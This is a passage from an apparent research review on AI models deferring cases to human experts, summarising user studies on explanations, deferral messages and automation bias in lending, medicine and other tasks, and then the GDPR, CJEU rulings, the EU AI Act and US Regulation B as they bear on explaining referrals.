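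Presentation caused errors too. Job levels were numbered, and many people assumed that the model's confidence rose steadily with the number, which it did not. This assumption accounted for 39 of the 41 wrong answers about categories in the group that saw tables of employees, and 21 of 27 in the group that saw graphs. Le and colleagues recommend labeling categories with words instead of numbers. They also found that people were unwilling to extend a trend past the end of a graph, so a graph should cover every value that people may ask about.

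### Better learning without better decisions

People can understand a model and still make bad decisions with its help. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) note in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* that earlier studies of many tasks found that people given recommendations with explanations tend to follow wrong advice. The researchers suspected that this was partly because most explanations justify the system's answer without addressing the foil, the answer that the person had in mind.

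Participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. For Natalie, who is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible, the AI suggests pilates. An ordinary explanation lists everything that makes pilates suitable. The contrastive version says that many people would choose resistance training, and explains that pilates does more for flexibility. A second model, trained on other people's answers, predicted this likely mistake. The explanation is contrastive but not counterfactual, because it compares two answers for Natalie without changing anything about her.

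The researchers analysed results from 628 people. Each did five tasks alone, 14 with one kind of help or none, and then five more alone. The AI was simulated, and it was right on about 71 per cent of tasks. The table gives accuracy on the last five tasks, adjusted for how well people did on the first five:

| Help during the 14 tasks | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% |
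| Contrast with a random answer | 41% |
| Contrast with the person's own first answer | 43% |
| Contrast with the predicted answer | 47% |

People learned significantly more from the predicted contrast than from the ordinary explanation, though the effect was fairly small (0.35 standard deviations). The predicted contrast's advantage over a random contrast could be due to chance (p = 0.09), so it is less clear whether the foil has to be a likely mistake.

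Decisions made with the AI's help did not improve. Accuracy was 56 per cent with the predicted contrast and 58 per cent with the ordinary explanation. When the AI was wrong, people in both groups gave its answer 58 per cent of the time. That figure exaggerates the AI's influence, because its wrong suggestion was always the mistake people were most likely to make anyway. A better measure is people's accuracy when the AI gave bad advice, which was 14 per cent, compared with 29 per cent on the same kind of task without AI.

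People's sense of competence didn't correlate with how much they learned, and those who enjoyed the task more learned very slightly less. People who felt more connected to the AI followed it more often when it was wrong. A lender that chooses explanations by a satisfaction survey could therefore pick the wrong ones.

### Teaching people where a model is weak

Another approach is to teach people in advance which cases a model handles well. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) studied the reverse handover, in which a person decides whether to leave a question to the model. The questions were about Wikipedia passages, and the simulated model was always right on some topics and always wrong on others.

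In each lesson, the person answered a question, learned whether they and the model were right, and then saw two more examples from the edge of the same group of questions. The model was the better choice for one example and the person for the other, so the two formed a contrastive pair about who should answer. The person then wrote a rule, such as "the AI is good at music". After nine lessons, they answered 15 test questions.

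The researchers compared this with two alternatives, with 50 people in each group. One group's lessons used LIME, a program that highlights the words that most influence a prediction, and had no contrasting pairs. The other group had no lessons but could see the model's answer before choosing whether to use it. The scores measure how closely the words of the final answer matched the correct one, out of 100:

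| Questions | Lessons with pairs | Lessons with highlights | No lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 58.2 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| Those people answered themselves | 67.6 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| Those people left to the model | 50.7 | 48.1 | 57.8 |

The lessons with pairs helped people recognise the questions they should answer themselves, but not the ones they should leave to the model. Overall, people who had these lessons did no better than people who had none, though the group without lessons had the advantage of seeing the model's answers.

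Half of the people who saw pairs worked out the right rules, compared with 14 of the 50 who saw highlights. Those who got the rules right scored 62.8, against 53.5 for the rest of their group, though even they often failed to follow their own rules. The researchers couldn't randomly assign who understood the rules, so those who did may have scored higher because they were more careful readers.

In a later study, *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023), software writes the rules. It searches for groups of cases where people rely on a model too much or too little, and prompts a language model to describe each group. It then looks for cases outside the group that fit the description and cases inside it that don't, and prompts the language model for a better description. In one example, the first description covered highways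 at night in various kinds of weather. A busy city street at night also came close to fitting, so the final description specified clear, uncongested highways.

The researchers tested lessons based on these descriptions on two tasks: finding traffic lights in blurred photographs, and answering exam questions with the help of GPT-3.5, a language model much weaker than current ones. Beside each case, some people also saw a recommendation on whether to rely on the model and a description of the group the case belonged to.

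| Condition | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with model | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Same, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Same, with recommendations only | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Same, with both | 79.9% | 73.7% |

The lessons significantly improved accuracy on traffic lights, compared with using the model without them, but had no effect on the exam questions. The model was so much better than people at the exam questions that there was probably little to gain from teaching them when to overrule it. It is unclear how much the descriptions contributed. Simpler lessons, without descriptions and with groups that another program had chosen, led to 80.4 per cent accuracy on traffic lights, against 82.6 per cent with the full lessons, and the difference could easily be chance.

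The recommendations in these experiments come closest to giving people a reason, with each case, for who should decide it, but they did not clearly help. On their own, they seemed to make people less accurate on exam questions, although this result was no longer significant after Mozannar and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. On traffic lights, people who had taken the lessons used the model's answer 67 per cent of the time with recommendations and 26 per cent without them, but the recommendations did not make them more accurate.

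### What to tell the expert

When a model defers, the system's designers have to decide what the expert sees. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, gave 198 people 80 photographs from automatic wildlife cameras and asked whether each contained an animal. The participants didn't know that a model had deferred all 80. They saw 20 with no message, 20 with a note that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction and 20 with both.

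People were right 61.9 per cent of the time when they saw only the note about deferral, and 58.4 per cent of the time when they saw no message. The researchers assigned photographs to messages at random, so the note probably caused the improvement. They suggest people concentrated harder because they expected a difficult photograph, but they did not test this.

Showing people the model's prediction lowered their average accuracy from 60.2 to 57.8 per cent. On photographs the model got wrong, people who saw only its prediction were right 41.9 per cent of the time, against about 50 per cent for those who saw the other messages. Photographs that were hard for the model tended to be hard for the participants too, so people were most easily influenced by its predictions when those were most likely to be wrong.

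In medicine, even just telling clinicians that a model has deferred can cause harm. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians in nine American states to treat patients from written case descriptions. The patients had trouble breathing, possibly from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these. The model gave a separate prediction for each condition. One group of clinicians saw all its predictions, including wrong ones. For the other group, the software withheld the wrong predictions and a few correct ones, and displayed "the model defers to you" instead.

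The table covers the conditions for which the model's prediction was one that the software would withhold:

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to its normal level, but clinicians still missed more treatments than they did without AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some of them took a missing prediction for a disease as a sign that the patient didn't have it, or gave more weight to the diseases that still had predictions. But every clinician in that group had to confirm beforehand that a deferral didn't indicate whether the patient had the disease. Clinicians who had used such tools before missed only 2 percentage points more treatments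 than without AI, compared with 13 for the others. The experienced group also included more doctors and older people, so experience may not be the cause. Everyone did the cases without AI first, so tiredness might also explain some of the difference.

The two studies are compatible because they make different comparisons. In the wildlife study, everyone judged deferred photographs, and the study tested whether telling people about the deferral helped. The clinical study compared clinicians' decisions after a deferral with their decisions before they had seen the AI at all, and the clinicians often saw predictions about the same patient's other possible diseases. Both results are a problem for learning to defer, which usually estimates an expert's accuracy from decisions made without the model. A hospital that relied on such records would expect its clinicians to miss 31 per cent of needed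 treatments in these cases, but they might miss 42 per cent after a deferral.

Neither study gave people a reason for the deferral. A reason might have helped the clinicians, for example by showing that the model made no prediction about pneumonia because the X-ray was hard to read. But a counterfactual could also reveal the prediction that the deferral was meant to withhold. The loan applicant's file, for example, went to an officer because the model gave a 55 per cent chance of repayment. If the officer is told that the model would have approved the loan with £13,000 more income, or refused it with £21,000 less, the officer can easily work out that the model leaned towards approval. The wildlife study suggests that knowing this could make the officer's decision worse. It may be safer to say that a decent income and heavy debts nearly cancelled out, which explains the doubt without showing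 which way the model leaned.

### Advice that nobody asked for

A system can also leave every decision to a person and choose only when to show its advice. In *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) trained software to show advice where it was most likely to improve a person's decision. They compared this with letting people request advice, in two studies with 545 participants in total. Each person classified 20 items, either noisy photographs or emails that might be fraudulent, and could receive advice on at most 6 or 14 of them.

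On photographs, people were right 80 per cent of the time when the software chose whether to show advice and 77 per cent when they chose for themselves, a significant difference. On emails the figures were 82 and 83 per cent, no real difference. One possible reason is that people followed 96 per cent of the advice about emails when they had asked for it, but only 85 per cent when they hadn't.

The researchers then calculated that accuracy would have been 85 per cent if the model's answer had replaced the person's whenever the software showed advice about an email. So people lost some of the benefit by overruling good advice. This result doesn't show that they would have trusted the same advice more if they had requested it, because people probably ask when they are unsure, and unsure people are more likely to follow advice. A short reason for offering the advice might also have helped, but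 Giacchetta and colleagues did not test one.

### Applicants and managers

Most of these experiments are about the person who makes the decision. They provide evidence about telling experts that a case was deferred to them, but not about explaining the deferral with a counterfactual. None put participants in the position of an applicant whose file had gone to an officer, or of a manager choosing a threshold.

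The work on confidence scores comes closest to what a manager needs. A manager who can predict a model's confidence and knows the threshold can predict what a reject option will do with a file. Under learning to defer, the manager would also have to predict the officer's accuracy. A manager has to choose one threshold for thousands of files, so predicting single cases well may not be enough. A useful test would be to give managers the explanations, ask them how many files the model would pass on at a new threshold and how many mistakes would follow, and compare their answers with the system's actual results at that threshold.

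For applicants, the most useful measure is what they do next. An applicant might treat a referral to an officer as a bad sign, much as some clinicians may have treated the lack of a prediction from the model as a diagnosis. Someone who hears that the model would have decided the file itself if their income were £43,000 might start looking for a better-paid job, even though the file was referred only because an officer was free that day. Researchers could test this by giving volunteers invented loan files, some of which contain a wrong entry. Each volunteer could receive no reason for the referral, a counterfactual about the file, or a counterfactual about the officer's queue. Researchers could then record who finds the wrong entry, who tries to change something that doesn't need changing, and who wrongly concludes that the lender has already refused the loan.

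## What the law asks to be explained

When a model defers a loan application to an officer, the applicant may never learn why, or even that it happened, unless a law requires the lender to say so. Legislators mostly had refusals in mind when they wrote rules on automated decisions, so what those rules require for a referral partly has to be inferred.

### The GDPR and the 2017 view

Three parts of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, matter most. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own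 view and contest the decision.

Article 15(1)(h) lets the person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision. Recital 71 mentions a right to "an explanation of the decision reached", but recitals help courts interpret a law and don't create rights by themselves.

Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation, and that even a binding right would cover only solely automated decisions with significant effects. They proposed that organisations should voluntarily offer counterfactuals for approvals as well as refusals, whether or not a human took part in the decision. An applicant would then get a counterfactual even if an officer had made the decision by relying mainly on a model's score.

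Britain kept a version of the GDPR when it left the EU but has since amended its Article 22, so British lenders face somewhat different rules.

### A variation in the personal data

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, has since found a right to an explanation in Article 15. The case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), began when a mobile operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet to refuse a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract. Dun & Bradstreet told CK only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested very good credit.

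An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought the company should disclose much more: the data it had used, its formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the account. Such a list might have contained useful contrastive pairs, but it would have exposed other people's data.

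The CJEU ruled that CK had a "genuine right to an explanation" of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court added that the Vienna court "could, inter alia, find that it is sufficiently transparent and intelligible" to tell CK how far "a variation in the personal data" would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

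This comes close to endorsing counterfactual explanations but doesn't require them. The sentence uses the word "could", leaves the choice to the national court, and concerns profiling of the kind in CK's case. The formal answer at the end of the judgment, which sets out how courts must interpret Article 15(1)(h), doesn't mention variations. The CJEU's press release gives the idea more prominence but also says only that it "could in particular be appropriate".

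The sentence also doesn't require the change to be the smallest one, or one that the person could make. The expert's examples of CK's data were her date of birth, address and sex. If she would have passed with a different address, telling her so might give her grounds for a complaint, but would be poor advice on how to get a phone.

The requirement to explain what the company "actually applied" probably rules out some of the methods described earlier. A counterfactual from a decision tree that only approximates the system, or from a language model predicting its own behaviour, may prove wrong when someone reruns the system. It would then be hard to call it an account of the procedure the company applied. This is an inference, since the judgment does not discuss such methods.

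Companies also can't refuse to explain a decision just by calling the information a trade secret. According to the CJEU, a company that makes this claim must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. The CJEU also held that the GDPR doesn't allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. A lender that wanted to keep its referral thresholds secret might therefore have to show them to the authority or a court.

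### When a score counts as the decision

The right to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h) applies only when a decision is solely automated. In the case behind the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but would not say which factors it had used or how much each one counted. It argued that the lenders who used its scores made the decisions.

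The CJEU held that Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. It also held that a score can itself be the decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The CJEU relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", but it gave no percentage at which a score becomes a decision.

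The CJEU was partly concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would owe the applicant no explanation, and the bank generally couldn't give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court also read Article 22 as a general prohibition, so a company needs one of the exceptions even if nobody objects.

According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the judgment covers banks whose staff took part in decisions but followed the score almost every time. That reading seems right, so a lender can't avoid Article 22 just by having an officer sign each refusal.

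### The AI Act's right and its uncertain start

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, includes a right to an explanation that applies even when a decision isn't solely automated. Article 86, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organisation to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right.

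Article 86 covers the systems listed in Annex III, which include software that assesses people's creditworthiness. Software that reads chest X-rays is normally high-risk because it is a medical device, not because it is on that list, so a patient whose scan went to a radiologist would usually have no right under Article 86.

In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus on AI (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) amended the Act and postponed the main rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It did not change the wording of Article 86, which is in a different chapter and keeps the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, so on paper the right already applies.

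It is much less clear whether anyone can use the Article 86 right yet. The rules that define which systems are high-risk are among those postponed. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed date only if the design changes significantly afterwards. "Operators" includes lenders that use a system they bought. Read literally, this exempts every credit-scoring system now in service, perhaps for years. A court might instead treat Article 86 as a separate right that applicants have had since August. The literal reading seems stronger, but it is still an inference.

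Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by European digital-rights groups, warns that the exemption gives companies a reason to release systems before the deadline. The Omnibus also postponed the duty to tell people that a high-risk system was used in a decision about them. Until that duty applies, an applicant might have a right to an explanation without knowing to ask for one.

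The Digital Omnibus on AI did not amend the GDPR. The European Commission separately proposed amending it, and according to AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers in Brussels, the proposal would have moved away from the general ban on solely automated decisions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that by March, national governments appeared to have dropped the changes to Article 22 from a draft compromise, which is a negotiating text and doesn't change the law.

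### Principal reasons in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, whether a person or a program made the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of their right to request them. It isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet the lender's internal standards.

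These reasons are less informative than a counterfactual in one respect, because they don't have to include an amount. The regulation's official commentary accepts "length of residence" as a reason, without a statement of how long would have been enough. It also advises against giving more than four reasons.

The commentary lets lenders choose reasons in several ways. One is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed. Suppose the pass mark is 60:

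| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 22 | 25 |
| Debts | 13 | 25 |
| Time in job | 20 | 10 |
| Total | 55 | 60 |

The principal reason is debt, where the applicant is 12 points below the average. But the applicant needs only five more points to be approved. If that takes either \$4,000 more income or \$10,000 less debt, the smaller change in dollars is to income. The notice would then give debt as the principal reason while the counterfactual changes income, and both would be correct. Someone has to choose what the applicant is compared with, just as someone has to choose how to measure distance in a counterfactual search.

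### What a referral changes

Under the GDPR, the status of a refusal after a referral depends on what the officer does with the file:

| What happens | Solely automated? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses and nobody looks at the file | Yes | Settled |
| A credit agency's low score leads to refusal in almost all cases | Yes, and the score is itself the decision | Settled by the SCHUFA judgment |
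| The lender's own model produces the score and the officer almost always follows it | Probably | Inference |
| The officer studies the file and often disagrees with the model | Probably not | Inference from the wording of Article 22 |

The third row is uncertain because a lender with its own model knows how the score was produced, so the gap in protection that concerned the CJEU does not arise. But European data-protection authorities adopted guidelines in 2018 that require human involvement to be more than a token gesture, by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. An officer who always agrees with the model would probably not meet that standard.

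A genuine deferral is less likely to have this problem, since the model refers a file when its prediction is uncertain, and a score near 0.5 gives an officer little to follow. A lender can check its records to see whether officers are following the score anyway. If they refuse 97 of every 100 referred files that score just below 0.5 and approve 97 of every 100 that score just above it, the score still determines most of the decisions.

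The referral itself may be a decision under Article 22, since it is an automated act about a particular person and the CJEU interprets "decision" broadly. It is less clear whether its effects are significant enough. Waiting a day for an officer is unlikely to be, but if officers refuse 95 of every 100 referred files, a referral leads to refusal about as reliably as a low SCHUFA score did, and the court's reasoning about the score should then apply to the referral. A referral could also do harm through delay, for example if a bank's software freezes an account until someone reviews it. The freeze is then the more obvious decision, and it takes effect before any human sees the file. The judgments don't address either situation.

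If the final refusal counts as solely automated, the applicant can ask for the procedure and principles that the lender applied, which should include the referral rule if it affected the result. However, the CJEU's sentence about variations covers only personal data, and the length of an officer's queue is not the applicant's personal data. A lender might satisfy a court by saying how much more income would have changed the result, without mentioning that the file went to an officer because one was free.

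If the officer really made the decision, Article 15(1)(h) probably gives no right to an explanation, so an applicant can lose that right when the model refers the case to a human. The applicant still has the ordinary right to see their own data. The CJEU applied that right to CK's credit profile, and it probably also covers the model's score and the record of the referral. An applicant who obtained the score and knew the lender's approval threshold could work out what the model would have decided, which is the outcome counterfactual.

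Article 86 fits a referral better than the GDPR does, because it requires an explanation of the system's role. If an officer refused a loan partly on the basis of the model's score, the lender should have to say that the model scored the file and referred it to the officer. It is doubtful whether the article applies if the officer never saw the model's output. It also gives no right to an explanation to applicants who are still waiting or who got the loan.

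The most explicit rule about referrals is in the commentary to Regulation B, a US lending regulation. A referral is probably not an adverse action under the regulation, since the lender hasn't refused anything yet, so it requires no notice of its own. But if a scoring system neither approves nor refuses an application because it falls in a "gray band", and a person then assesses it and refuses the loan, the lender must give reasons from both stages. The notice might cite heavy debts from the scoring stage and unverified employment from the officer's review. The lender would not have to disclose that the model had left the decision to the officer.
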